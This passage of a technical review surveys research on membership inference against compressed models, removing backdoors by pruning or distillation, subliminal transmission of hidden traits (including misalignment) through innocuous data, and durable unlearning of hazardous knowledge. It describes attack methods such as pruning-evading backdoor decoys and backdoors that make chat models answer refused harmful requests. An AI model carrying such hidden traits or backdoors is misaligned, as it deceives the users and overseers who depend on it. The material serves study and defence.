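- **A weaker attack would have missed much of the leak.** A cheaper version of LiRA, which trains no shadow models on the record, found almost no members of the 2-bit TinyImageNet networks. The full version found 10% to 13% with AdaRound and OBC, the third method in the study.
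- **The attack may not have been fully adaptive.** Zhang and colleagues describe quantizing the target but not the shadow models. If the shadow models stayed at full precision, their losses were a poor guide to those of a three-valued network, and an attacker who also quantized the shadow models might find more members.

### Pruning as a defence and as a risk

*Against Membership Inference Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) claims that pruning is an effective defence. Its method prunes a network to several levels of sparsity, trains an attack on each version, and keeps the version that gives the attack the least advantage. The table shows some of the paper's results before and after pruning.

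| Network and data | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 99.3% → 99.4% | 67.0% → 53.4% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 91.3% → 91.4% | 62.0% → 59.0% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 64.8% → 66.9% | 67.6% → 58.6% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 | 64.1% → 57.7% | 66.2% → 62.7% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.8% → 69.3% | 66.2% → 61.3% |

Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. The best possible attack has a gain of

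G = −log 4 + 2 · JS

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the distributions of the model's outputs on members and non-members differ. If JS is zero, the attacker can only guess. But this is true of any model, pruned or not. Wang and colleagues do not prove that pruning lowers JS. They expect it to, because pruning can reduce overfitting.

The largest improvement in the table, on MNIST, is hard to trust. When Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of network with differential privacy, at ε = 6.28, the attack's accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 67.0% for the undefended network. The noise added during differentially private training should make a network leak less, so something was probably wrong with the comparison. All their results are average accuracies, which could hide a few badly exposed records.

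Yuan and Zhang came to the opposite conclusion after attacking 255 pruned networks. They found that pruning widened the confidence gap in most settings. Training after pruning often reuses the original data, and fitting the remaining weights to the same records again may make the network memorize them more. Attacks were usually more accurate on pruned networks than on equally accurate originals, and an attacker did not need to know the sparsity or the pruning method.

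But their comparison exaggerates the increase, because they attacked the pruned networks with SAMIA and the originals with a simpler threshold attack. They also ran each experiment only once. The wider confidence gaps don't depend on the choice of attack, so they are better evidence that pruning can increase leakage.

*CompLeak* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used the same attacks on the original and pruned networks. For VGG16 on Mini-ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet, the SAMIA attack was 61.9% accurate on the original network, 61.7% after pruning 60% of the weights, and 59.7% after pruning 90%. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the RMIA attack identified 3.4% of members on both the original and the 60%-pruned network, and 2.3% on the 90%-pruned network. Moderate pruning gave this network almost no protection, and heavy pruning reduced the attacks' success slightly.

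Yuan and Zhang propose adding a penalty during fine-tuning that makes the network's outputs on different records more alike. They report that it considerably reduces the leakage of membership information while preserving accuracy and sparsity. This supports the idea that the training after pruning affects leakage at least as much as the number of weights removed.

### Several versions of the same model

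Model owners often publish an original model and one or more compressed copies for users with different devices. Li and colleagues found examples on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, including one network at full size and at three levels of pruning. Each copy may leak no more than the original, but an attacker can compare the versions.

Compression tends to change a model's outputs more on training examples (members) than on other examples (non-members). Suppose pruning lowers a model's confidence from 99% to 85% on a training photograph, but only from 70% to 69% on a new one. The 14-point drop suggests that the original model had memorized details of the training photograph that the pruned copy lost.

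Li and colleagues turn this into an attack in four steps:

1. Train a shadow model, and make a compressed copy of it in the same way as the owner of the target did.
2. Query both versions with records whose membership is known, and put the two lists of probabilities side by side.
3. Train a classifier to distinguish members from non-members using these pairs of lists.
4. Query the real original and its compressed copy, and give their outputs to the classifier.

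With more copies, a second classifier combines the results and uses how the loss changes as compression increases. The table shows results for VGG16 on Mini-ImageNet. The attacks on single models use RMIA.

| What the attacker can query | Attack accuracy | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9% | 3.4% |
| 8-bit copy | 66.4% | 3.2% |
| Original and one copy with 60% of weights pruned | 84.1% | 39.0% |
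| Original and 8-bit copy | 91.1% | 81.0% |
| Original and four pruned copies | 94.8% | 61.3% |
| Original and eight compressed copies | 98.8% | 95.7% |
| Four pruned copies, no original | 71.3% | 2.6% |
| Eight compressed copies, no original | 71.4% | 8.8% |

(The eight copies are four pruned ones, one with 8-bit weights, and three that engineers call clustered, in which the weights in each layer share 4, 8 or 16 values.)

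Releasing an 8-bit copy with the original model raises the share of exposed members from about 3% to 81%, even though the copy seems harmless when tested alone. Access to the original is important. Li and colleagues report that using eight copies without it raises attack accuracy by 9.7 points over SAMIA. But RMIA reaches 67.4% accuracy on just one of the pruned copies, so the advantage over the best single-model attack is about 4 points. With four pruned copies and no original, their attack finds fewer members at a 0.1% false positive rate than RMIA finds with one model.

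Li and colleagues also trained four uncompressed versions of the network with different settings and random seeds. Comparing these with the original gave an accuracy of at most 72.7%, so having more models to query does not explain the result by itself. Compressed copies are more informative because they start from the original's weights and change in a more regular way.

Li and colleagues attribute much of the leak to retraining with the original data. When they retrained a pruned network on only 10% of its training records, their attack was 64.2% accurate on those records and 61.0% accurate on the rest. When they used 90% of the records, the two figures were almost equal. Retraining on a small share of the records therefore puts those records at greater risk.

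Rounding without retraining seems to be safer. Li and colleagues trained the language models BERT and GPT-2 to classify film reviews and then rounded them to 8 bits. Membership inference attacks that compared the original with the rounded copy were at most 78.8% accurate for BERT and 76.7% for GPT-2. The best attacks on the originals alone reached 83.7% and 79.6%, so an attacker gained nothing from the comparison.

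These attacks assume that the attacker has data similar to the training set, knows how the owner compressed the model, and can see the model's probabilities for every class. Returning only the predicted class would remove much of the information the attacks use. Li and colleagues expect their attack to fail on large language models that generate text, because these models are trained on most documents only a few times and membership inference on them often does no better than guessing.

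Differential privacy also protects against comparisons between versions of a model, if it covers every step that uses private data. Rounding a model already trained with differential privacy does not weaken the guarantee, but retraining a pruned copy on the private records uses the data again. Choosing a rounding scheme with private records also uses them again. Zhang and colleagues chose theirs with 1,024 training images for each network.

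### Students that never see the private records

Distillation seems to offer more direct protection, because the student can learn from data other than the teacher's training data. PATE adds noise to the votes of many teachers, which gives its students a provable privacy guarantee. Other methods leave out the noise to preserve accuracy, and support their privacy claims with tests instead of a proof.

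In *Membership Privacy for Machine Learning Models Through Knowledge Transfer*, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) train an ordinary teacher on the private records, then train a student to match the teacher's probabilities on separate, unlabelled reference data. They publish only the student. They prefer reference inputs on which the teacher is confident, because its predictions on them depend less on particular training records.

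They compared this with adversarial regularization, which trains a model to resist a simulated membership attack, and reported that the distilled networks were more accurate on test data when the two methods gave similar protection. But this kind of distillation needs suitable reference data, which a hospital, for example, may not have.

SELENA, by Tang, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Membership Inference Attacks by Self-Distillation Through a Novel Ensemble Architecture*, avoids the need for other data:

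1. Train 25 models on overlapping parts of the private data, leaving each record out of 10 of them.
2. For each training record, average the outputs of the 10 models that did not train on it.
3. Train a student on all the records, with these averages in place of the labels.

The student learns to respond to each training record as if it were new, because its target comes from models that never saw the record. Tang and colleagues could have published the 25 models with the same rule for choosing which ones answer. They prove that this would stop attacks that only query the record itself. But an attacker could query a slightly altered copy. If the rule did not match the copy to the original record, it could choose models that had memorized that record. The student avoids this weakness because it does not look up which records it trained on.

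### What students leak about the teacher's data

Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, tested whether distillation protects private data when the student learns about it only through the teacher. They adapted the likelihood ratio attack by training shadow teachers with and without a record and distilling a student from each. Distillation alone gave only limited privacy. The attacks could identify members of the teacher's training set even when nobody had queried the teacher on them.

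This is possible because a training record also affects a teacher's answers to other inputs. Suppose a teacher was trained on an unusual photograph of a cat with the wrong label, "dog". It may assign a slightly higher probability to "dog" for photographs of similar cats. A student that learns from those answers learns the error too, and an attacker can look for it by querying the student with the unusual photograph.

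Jagielski and colleagues found that their attacks worked best when the student's and teacher's data were similar, or when the attacker could add records to the teacher's data. SELENA trains its teacher models and its student on the same records. The 10 models that supply a record's target were not trained on that record, but the other 15 were, and they help supply the targets for other records.

*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tested SELENA and four other defences with stronger attacks, and looked at the most vulnerable records instead of the average. It concludes that earlier tests underestimated the leaks by a factor of about ten. None of the five defences did as well as carefully tuned DP-SGD, even though DP-SGD used so little noise that its formal guarantee was meaningless. A student may therefore protect most people in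 the training set and still expose those with unusual records.

### Condensed training sets

Dataset condensation, also called dataset distillation, compresses the training data instead of the model. It produces a small set of synthetic examples, such as ten images per class, designed so that a network trained on them performs as similarly as possible to one trained on the full set. Unlike knowledge distillation, it doesn't train a student model to imitate a teacher.

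Dong, Zhao and Lyu (2022) argued in *Privacy for Free* that dataset condensation protects privacy as a side effect. They analysed a simplified case with linear feature extractors, in which n real examples are condensed into m synthetic ones. One real record then has an effect of order m/n on the distribution of the trained network's weights. If 50,000 images are condensed to 500, this ratio is 0.01. They also ran membership inference attacks, including a likelihood-based one, and reported that networks trained on the synthetic images resisted them. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICML.

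Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022) published a rebuttal, *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"*, describing major flaws in both the theory and the experiments. They argue that the results contain no statistically significant evidence that condensation gives more privacy than a naive baseline.

Condensation has to be compared with a baseline because using less data lowers average leakage anyway. If a network is trained on 500 images picked at random from 50,000, the other 49,500 cannot leak. An attack will find few members of the full set, although the 500 chosen images may be completely exposed. To establish that condensation itself protects privacy, researchers would have to show that it leaks less than such simple methods at the same accuracy. Carlini and colleagues also point to published results in which DP-SGD gave better accuracy than condensation and a provably lower rate of successful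 membership attacks.

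## Removing backdoors and hidden traits by pruning or distillation

People who download a model, or pay another company to train one, can't easily tell whether it has a backdoor, because tests on ordinary inputs usually don't reveal one. Researchers who design defences mostly assume the defender has the model's weights and some clean examples but does not know the trigger. They measure the model's accuracy on clean inputs and the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs with the trigger that get the answer the attacker wanted.

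Pruning and distillation have each lowered the success rate of backdoor attacks on image classifiers to a few percent. The evidence for language models is weaker, and distillation can also pass a teacher model's hidden traits on to its student.

### Fine-pruning

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) reproduced three backdoors from earlier work. In a face recognition network, a certain pair of sunglasses made the network identify any wearer as one chosen person. In a network for spoken digits, a noise pattern made it classify each digit as the next digit. In a traffic sign network, a Post-it note on a sign made it assign a random wrong class.

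In these networks, the trigger activated units that stayed almost silent on clean inputs. Liu and colleagues therefore proposed the following defence:

1. Run the network on clean inputs and record the average activation of each unit in the last convolutional layer.
2. Delete the least active unit and measure the accuracy on clean inputs again.
3. Repeat step 2 until the accuracy falls below a chosen limit.
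4. Fine-tune the pruned network on clean inputs, which means training it a little further at a low learning rate.

They first tried steps 1 to 3 alone. The first units they removed did nothing for normal or triggered inputs, the next ones responded only to the trigger, and the last ones were useful for the normal task. A defender without the trigger can't see when the backdoor stops working, so she has to keep removing units until accuracy drops. The backdoors no longer worked well once 68% to 82% of the layer's units had been removed. When pruning continued until accuracy had dropped by about 4%, attack success was 0% for faces, 13% for speech and 35% for traffic signs.

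But an attacker who expects pruning can get around it. Liu and colleagues pruned a network before planting the backdoor, so the backdoor had to use the same units as the normal task. They then put the deleted units back as decoys. A defender who prunes this network removes the decoys first and leaves the backdoor intact. In the face network, accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time the backdoor stopped working. In the speech network, reducing attack success to 13% now lowered accuracy by 55%.

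Fine-tuning alone has the opposite weakness. Gradient descent changes a unit's weights only if some training input activates the unit, and clean inputs do not activate the units of an ordinary backdoor. But if the backdoor shares its units with the normal task, fine-tuning does change their weights. Combining pruning with fine-tuning should therefore work against either attacker. The table shows the attack success rates.

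| Network and attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary backdoor | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces, attacker expects pruning | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, ordinary backdoor | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Speech, attacker expects pruning | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary backdoor | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs, attacker expects pruning | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

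(For traffic signs, attack success is the share of the network's accuracy that the trigger destroys, so any wrong answer counts.)

Fine-pruning lowered accuracy on clean inputs by at most 0.2 percentage points. In the face network, fine-tuning alone was enough to stop the attack. Liu and colleagues write that fine-tuning and fine-pruning work equally well against an attacker who expects pruning, but in the speech network the attack still succeeded 52% of the time after fine-tuning and never after fine-pruning.

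The attacker in these tests had adapted to pruning but not to fine-pruning. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out an attacker finding weights that still contain the backdoor after fine-tuning. They suggest adding noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would certainly remove the backdoor, since fine-tuning would then amount to training the network from scratch.

### Methods that need less clean data

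Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, clean a network by distilling it from a repaired copy of itself. They fine-tune the copy on clean images and use it as the teacher, with the original backdoored network as the student. The student then trains on the same images to give the right answers and also to match the teacher's attention maps, which show how strongly a layer responds at each place in the image. The value of the map at one place is

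A = Σᵢ (activation of channel i)²

where each channel is the output of one filter. If three channels have activations of 1, 0 and 3, the value is 10, and nine-tenths of it comes from the strongest channel. The training loss is

classification loss + β · Σ over layers of ‖ A_T/‖A_T‖ − A_S/‖A_S‖ ‖

where A_T and A_S are the maps of the teacher and the student. Dividing each map by its length means that only the pattern has to match, and β sets how much the match counts. The method used 5% of the training data, or about 2,500 images for CIFAR-10.

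*Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (Wu and Wang, 2021) describes a method that prunes units unusually sensitive to changes in their weights and biases. It worked with 1% of the data, or 500 images. Wu and Wang multiplied each unit's weights and bias by factors between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, chosen to cause as many errors as possible on clean images. Backdoored networks made more errors than a clean one at the same ε, and they assigned most of the misclassified images to the attacker's target class, although no image contained the trigger. This is probably because the larger weights activate the dormant backdoor units.

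The method gives each unit a mask m between 0 and 1, which multiplies its weights, and trains the masks to minimize

α · (loss on clean images) + (1 − α) · (worst loss when the units change by up to ε)

It then deletes the units whose masks are below a threshold, with no fine-tuning afterwards. That few images are enough because each unit has only one mask, and ResNet-18 has only 4,810 units, compared with 11 million weights.

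Both papers compare their method with fine-tuning and fine-pruning on six attacks. The table gives average accuracy on clean images, followed by average attack success.

| Defence | Li and colleagues, 5% clean data | Wu and Wang, 1% clean data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% / 99.0% | 94.0% / 97.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 80.6% / 37.4% | 90.5% / 12.4% |
| Fine-pruning | 80.5% / 67.0% | 92.0% / 21.3% |
| Neural attention distillation | 80.8% / 7.2% | not tested |
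| Adversarial neuron pruning | not tested | 92.5% / 1.2% |

(Wu and Wang also fine-tuned at twice the learning rate, which reduced attack success to 3.0% but accuracy to 87.0%.)

The two columns show that fine-pruning is unreliable, but not which of the new methods is better, because they come from different networks and partly different attacks. Against BadNets, a simple attack that uses a small pattern as its trigger, fine-pruning left an attack success rate of 99.7% in the first study and 5.3% in the second, which had a fifth as much clean data. Li and colleagues suspect that their network was too small for fine-pruning. Its last convolutional layer has few units, so the backdoor and the normal task probably share them. This sharing may happen by itself in a small network, whereas an attacker had to arrange it in the 2018 experiments.

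In neural attention distillation, the student surprisingly seems to lose more of the backdoor than its teacher, a fine-tuned network. Average attack success was 37% for the teacher and 7% for the student. However, Li and colleagues set β separately for each attack, and someone who doesn't know which attack they are facing may choose a worse value. In *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that neural attention distillation still left a non-negligible attack success rate. They report better results when the student also matches the relations between the teacher's attention maps.

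### Pruning language models

*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) compared six ways to prune attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. The experiments used BERT, an older and fairly small language model, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. An unusual sentence structure triggered one backdoor, and a style of writing, such as that of the Bible, triggered the other. Triggers like these are hard to filter out because they have no odd word to look for.

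The gradient-based method is close to fine-pruning. It removes the attention heads whose weights have the smallest gradients on clean data, stops when accuracy falls to 85%, and then fine-tunes the model. Another method uses reinforcement learning to choose the heads. The table gives the share of negative sentences containing the trigger that the model classified as positive.

| Defence | Sentence structure | Writing style |
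|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 41.7% ± 4.0 | 35.4% ± 2.1 |
| Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate | 33.4% ± 3.9 | 28.2% ± 3.8 |
| Gradient-based pruning | 31.7% ± 0.9 | 30.3% ± 1.4 |
| Pruning by reinforcement learning | 35.5% ± 2.0 | 28.1% ± 1.5 |

The best pruning method for each trigger was hardly better than fine-tuning at a higher learning rate, although its results varied less between runs. More than a quarter of the sentences still flipped. Some of these errors may come from the rewriting rather than the backdoor, but the comparison lacks the clean model needed to tell how many. The defence also used about 60,000 clean sentences, far more than the image methods needed. Chapagain and colleagues did not test an attacker who expected pruning.

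In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) report much larger effects with a newer method on models that generate text. They consider backdoors that make a chat model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Their method first searches for words that make the model treat a harmful request like a harmless one, then prunes the neurons most closely tied to this effect. The search doesn't have to find the attacker's exact trigger, because altered versions of the triggers also worked.

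Before any defence, three kinds of backdoor succeeded on 66% to 70% of 50 harmful requests in Llama-2-7B-Chat, and on 38% to 58% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, when the request began with the trigger. Li and colleagues report that pruning reduced attack success by more than 95% in relative terms across six models, so a rate of 70% would fall to 3.5% or less. They intervened on only 0.1% of the neurons, and the models kept 97% of their ordinary test performance on average.

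This result is much better than the one for BERT, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Li and colleagues do not list an adaptive attack among their main results. Their method assumes that a small set of neurons carries the backdoor, and the 2018 attack on pruning worked by making that assumption false.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distilling a new student from the teacher's harmless outputs could avoid the search for backdoor units altogether. But Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in *Nature*, found that harmless-looking outputs can carry a hidden trait. They call this subliminal learning. The experiment, as van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe it,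 has five steps:

1. Give a model a trait, for example by telling it in its instructions that it loves owls. This is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher continue lists of random numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on these numbers. This is the student.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal, and compare its answers with those of a control student that learned from an ordinary model's numbers.

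The student names the teacher's favourite animal more often than the control does. Cloud and colleagues also used code and written-out reasoning instead of numbers, and found that misaligned behaviour can also pass to the student.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, explain how the numbers can carry a preference. For an output r, they define

G(r) = ln P(r | biased instructions) − average of ln P(r | neutral instructions)

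G is positive when the biased instructions make an output more likely. Its average over the biased teacher's outputs is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. This average is positive whenever the instructions change the distribution of outputs and zero otherwise.

Suppose a neutral model starts 10% of its numbers with a 7, and the instruction to love owls raises this to 12%. G then averages about 0.002 per number, and nobody reading the list would notice the difference. But over a training set of 10,000 lists of ten numbers, G adds up to about 210. Training makes the student more likely to produce these numbers, and one way it can do this is by becoming more like a model that loves owls. In experiments, G correlated weakly with the effect of a single training step (0.05 to 0.27) but strongly with the total change after 200 steps (0.77 to 0.85).

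This explanation depends on the student linking owls and sevens in the same way as the teacher. If the link is an accident of the teacher's weights, a model with different weights won't have it. Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and student did have to share a starting model. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested whether the links are accidental by adding random noise to the original model's weights and using the noisy model for both teacher and student. Noise should weaken meaningful links, such as one between cats and the number nine, and create more accidental ones. With the noise, subliminal learning became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. They say this does not prove that accidental links are the only cause.

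Traits may sometimes transfer between models that don't share a starting model. Liu and colleagues found that transfer between different models was substantially weaker than within one model, and they cite a study in which a trait passed between model families through filtered records of agents' actions.

### Replications and exceptions

Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced the animal experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and extended it to actors and politicians. In one of the largest effects, a student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for a control student. But Qwen students named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on numbers from teachers that favoured those animals. Preferences transferred less well through chess moves than through numbers, and a third model, Ministral 8B, showed almost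 no effect.

Inspecting the data is unlikely to reveal a teacher's bias. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a biased teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on how the student trains. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes each weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices beside it:

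W = W₀ + (α/r) · B·A

The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α is a fixed scaling factor. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, a rank of 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. In Qwen, the preference for cats transferred most strongly at rank 8, and the preferences for eagles, owls and wolves at rank 64. The effect was weaker at lower and higher ranks, and it disappeared when all the weights were trainable.

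The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. With Qwen's standard instructions in both training and testing, one set of students chose wolves 50.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% before training. When the test left out those instructions, the same students chose wolves only 12.9% of the time. Nief and colleagues recovered most of the effect by switching on the trained matrices only at the word "Qwen" in the instructions.

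The title of their paper may be too strong. Cloud and colleagues got their strongest and most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method OpenAI has not published. Studies of open models also contradict each other. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe got students based on Llama 3.1 8B to name the teacher's animal almost 100% of the time. Both groups used LoRA, but Hadley and Gultepe searched for good training settings for each model, which may explain the difference.

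The result for Ministral could have a similar cause. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained all their students at rank 8, which was far from the best rank for several animals in Qwen. They suggest that Ministral may have some property that prevents subliminal learning, but other ranks are worth trying first.

Liu and colleagues propose a defence that measures how far the student has moved towards the unwanted trait during training and adds a penalty when it moves too far. In one test, this reduced the share of malicious responses from 29.6% to 6.5%, with little loss of accuracy on the main task. However, the defence requires examples of instructions that produce the trait, so it can't protect against a trait nobody thought to look for.

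### What different kinds of distillation pass on

Unlike a preference for owls, which affects a model all the time, a backdoor affects it only when the trigger appears. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compares how well distillation passes on a backdoor and knowledge of test questions. Some of the teacher models had trained on one of two multiple-choice science tests, GPQA or ARC-Challenge. Others had a backdoor that made them refuse requests containing a trigger 99% to 100% of the time.

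The students learned from lists of numbers or answers to general questions, none of which contained the behaviour under study. Some students trained only on the teacher's text. Others learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which is closer to Hinton's original form of distillation. The table gives averages for four students from the Qwen and Gemma families. The last column is for the trigger that transferred best.

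| What the student learned from | GPQA score | ARC score | Refusals with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before distillation) | 26.3% | 72.7% | 0.8% |
| Numbers, text only | 29.4% | 75.1% | 1.1% |
| Numbers, with probabilities | 28.2% | 74.7% | 5.0% |
| Answers, text only | 31.1% | 75.9% | 1.1% |
| Answers, with probabilities | 31.1% | 75.2% | 57.5% |

The backdoor hardly transferred through text. Across all four triggers, students that learned from text refused 1.7% of requests with a trigger, slightly fewer than before distillation. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for ordinary answers, the rate rose as high as 85.5% in one Gemma student. A teacher's text contains little evidence of a backdoor if the trigger never appears, but its probabilities can still contain traces of it. PATE keeps its teachers' probabilities secret for a similar reason.

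Mansurov and colleagues conclude that knowledge of the tests passes through all four kinds of distillation, but the GPQA scores are weak evidence for this. The questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, and the students started barely above that. The test has only 198 questions, so a three-point gain is about six questions, and most experiments ran only once. For the smallest Qwen student, training on numbers from a teacher that had never trained on GPQA raised the score by 2.0 points, compared with 3.5 for numbers from the trained teacher.

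The ARC results for the same student are more convincing. It scored 56.3% after learning from the trained teacher's numbers and 47.4% after learning from an ordinary teacher's numbers. This student is smaller than its teacher, so the two can't have started from the same weights. Either subliminal learning doesn't always require the same starting weights, or models from one family are similar enough for it to work. The Gemma students gained almost nothing on ARC, perhaps because they already did well.

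The backdoor's failure to pass through text may also depend on the training method. The backdoor experiments updated all of the students' weights, and Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning of animal preferences disappears when all weights are trained. Students trained with LoRA might inherit more.

Attackers can also design backdoors that survive distillation. Some harmful behaviour appears only after quantization, so testing the original model is not enough if people will use a quantized copy.

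## Making the removal of a capability last

Developers sometimes want to remove a capability that nobody deliberately gave a model, such as knowledge from a language model's training data that could help someone make a weapon. Ordinary unlearning often only hides the capability, and a relearning attack or rounding the weights to 4 bits may then bring it back. Distillation can make the removal last longer, but it may take almost as much compute as training a new model.

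### Same outputs, different weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a model that behaves as if it had never learned something has really lost it. They trained small models from scratch in two settings, so that they knew exactly what each model had seen:

- **Language:** A model with 100 million weights learned from a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean. The goal was to remove the Korean and keep the English.
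- **Arithmetic:** A model with 300 million weights learned from English text and from problems such as "36 / 9 = 4", some of them written as short stories. The goal was to remove multiplication and division and keep addition and subtraction.

For each setting, they also trained an oracle, a model of the same shape that never saw the unwanted material. They then trained two students to match the oracle's probabilities, one starting from the model that had learned everything and the other from random weights. Both matched the oracle almost perfectly, on the unwanted material as well as the rest.

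Lee and colleagues then attacked all three models by training them on the unwanted material for 500 steps. They tried ten learning rates and recorded the attacker's best result at each point. The student that started from the full model relearned the material quickly, while the student that started from random weights relearned it about as slowly as the oracle.

The two students gave nearly the same outputs before the attack, so testing those outputs could hardly have distinguished them. Training probably changed the first student's weights just enough to hide its Korean ability. The second student never had any Korean ability and could not gain it from training on the oracle's outputs.

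The oracle is an important comparison because any model can learn Korean from Korean text, and the attack supplied about 8 million tokens of it. At best, removal makes relearning the skill as much work for the attacker as teaching it to a model that never had it.

### Distilling an unlearned model

A developer who had an oracle could simply release it. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced it with a model that had gone through ordinary unlearning, using one of three methods:

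- **Gradient difference** raises the loss on unwanted data and lowers it on data to keep.
- **Maximum entropy** trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when it sees unwanted data.
- **Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU)** pushes the model's activations on unwanted data in a random direction and keeps its other activations close to their old values.

These methods can suppress a skill almost completely. Maximum entropy raised the average loss on Korean from 3.5 to 12.4, close to the loss of about 12.5 (ln 256,000) that would result from giving equal probability to each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary. The loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. In the arithmetic setting, accuracy fell from 87% to 1% on multiplication and division, and from 88% to 80% on addition and subtraction.

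These unlearned models still relearned quickly. When Lee and colleagues distilled them into students with random starting weights, the students relearned much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained only on filtered data. The result was weakest for RMU in arithmetic, where the teacher was only 62% accurate on addition and subtraction and still solved 7% of the unwanted problems.

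The students learned from the teacher's full output probabilities, which can carry traces of behaviour that the text does not show. The students' random starting weights may have limited this transfer, since subliminal learning works best when the student and teacher start from the same weights.

Unlearning followed by distillation needs much less labelling than retraining on filtered data. Retraining requires finding all the unwanted material in the training set. Unlearning needed labels for less than 0.01% of the training set, and the distillation data needed none. But distilling into a randomly initialized student took as many training steps as the original training. The method is therefore most attractive to a developer who already plans to distil the model to make it cheaper to run.

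### Damaging the weights only partly

To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues start the student from a damaged copy of the teacher instead of from random weights. They call the method UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs:

1. Suppress the unwanted capability with an ordinary unlearning method. The result is the teacher.
2. Copy the teacher and damage every weight in the copy.
3. Distil the teacher into the copy until it regains 95% of the teacher's performance on the skills to keep, or until it has gone through the training data once.

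The damage follows the formula

θ′ = (1 − α)·θ + α·β·N

where θ is a weight of the teacher and N is a random number of the kind used to start a new network. The amount of damage depends on α, and β sets the size of the noise. If both are 1, the copy is a completely new network. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 and a random draw of −0.30 give 0.4 × 0.50 − 0.06 × 0.30 = 0.182. Most of the change here comes from shrinking the weight. For most values of α, the size of the noise made little difference to robustness.

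Damaging the copy more makes the capability harder to relearn, but the copy then takes longer to repair. Lee and colleagues measure robustness as the share of the gap between plain unlearning and filtered retraining that UNDO closes. For example, if accuracy on the unwanted task after an attack is 80% with plain unlearning, 20% with filtered retraining and 35% with UNDO, then UNDO has closed 45 of the 60 points, or 75%. For Korean, even α = 0.2 helped noticeably, and robustness rose roughly in line with compute. For arithmetic, the benefit was meaningful only at α = 0.55 and above.

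At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as filtered retraining and used 60% to 80% of the compute. However, this range includes only the student's training steps. The teacher also has to process every training example, which takes about a third as much compute as training a model of the same size on it. Including this raises the range to roughly 80% to 107%, so UNDO may save little compute at this setting.

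In these settings, two other methods designed to resist relearning lost much of their effect under the longer attacks, while UNDO held up better. One, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), looks for weights that can change slightly without much effect on the loss. The other, RepNoise, adds noise to the model's internal representations of unwanted material.

### Hazardous knowledge in a larger model

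Dangerous biology overlaps with ordinary biology, so it is harder to separate than Korean is from English. For a more realistic test, Lee and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion weights, on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. They unlearned biology or cybersecurity knowledge with maximum entropy or RMU, then applied UNDO with α = 0.25 and no noise, which shrinks every weight by a quarter. They attacked the models in seven ways, using different training texts and formats, and some attacks shrank the weights slightly before retraining.

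UNDO slowed relearning for both subjects and both unlearning methods. It also lowered the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 4.88% on average. Other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general knowledge, so UNDO lacked the clear lead it had in the small models.

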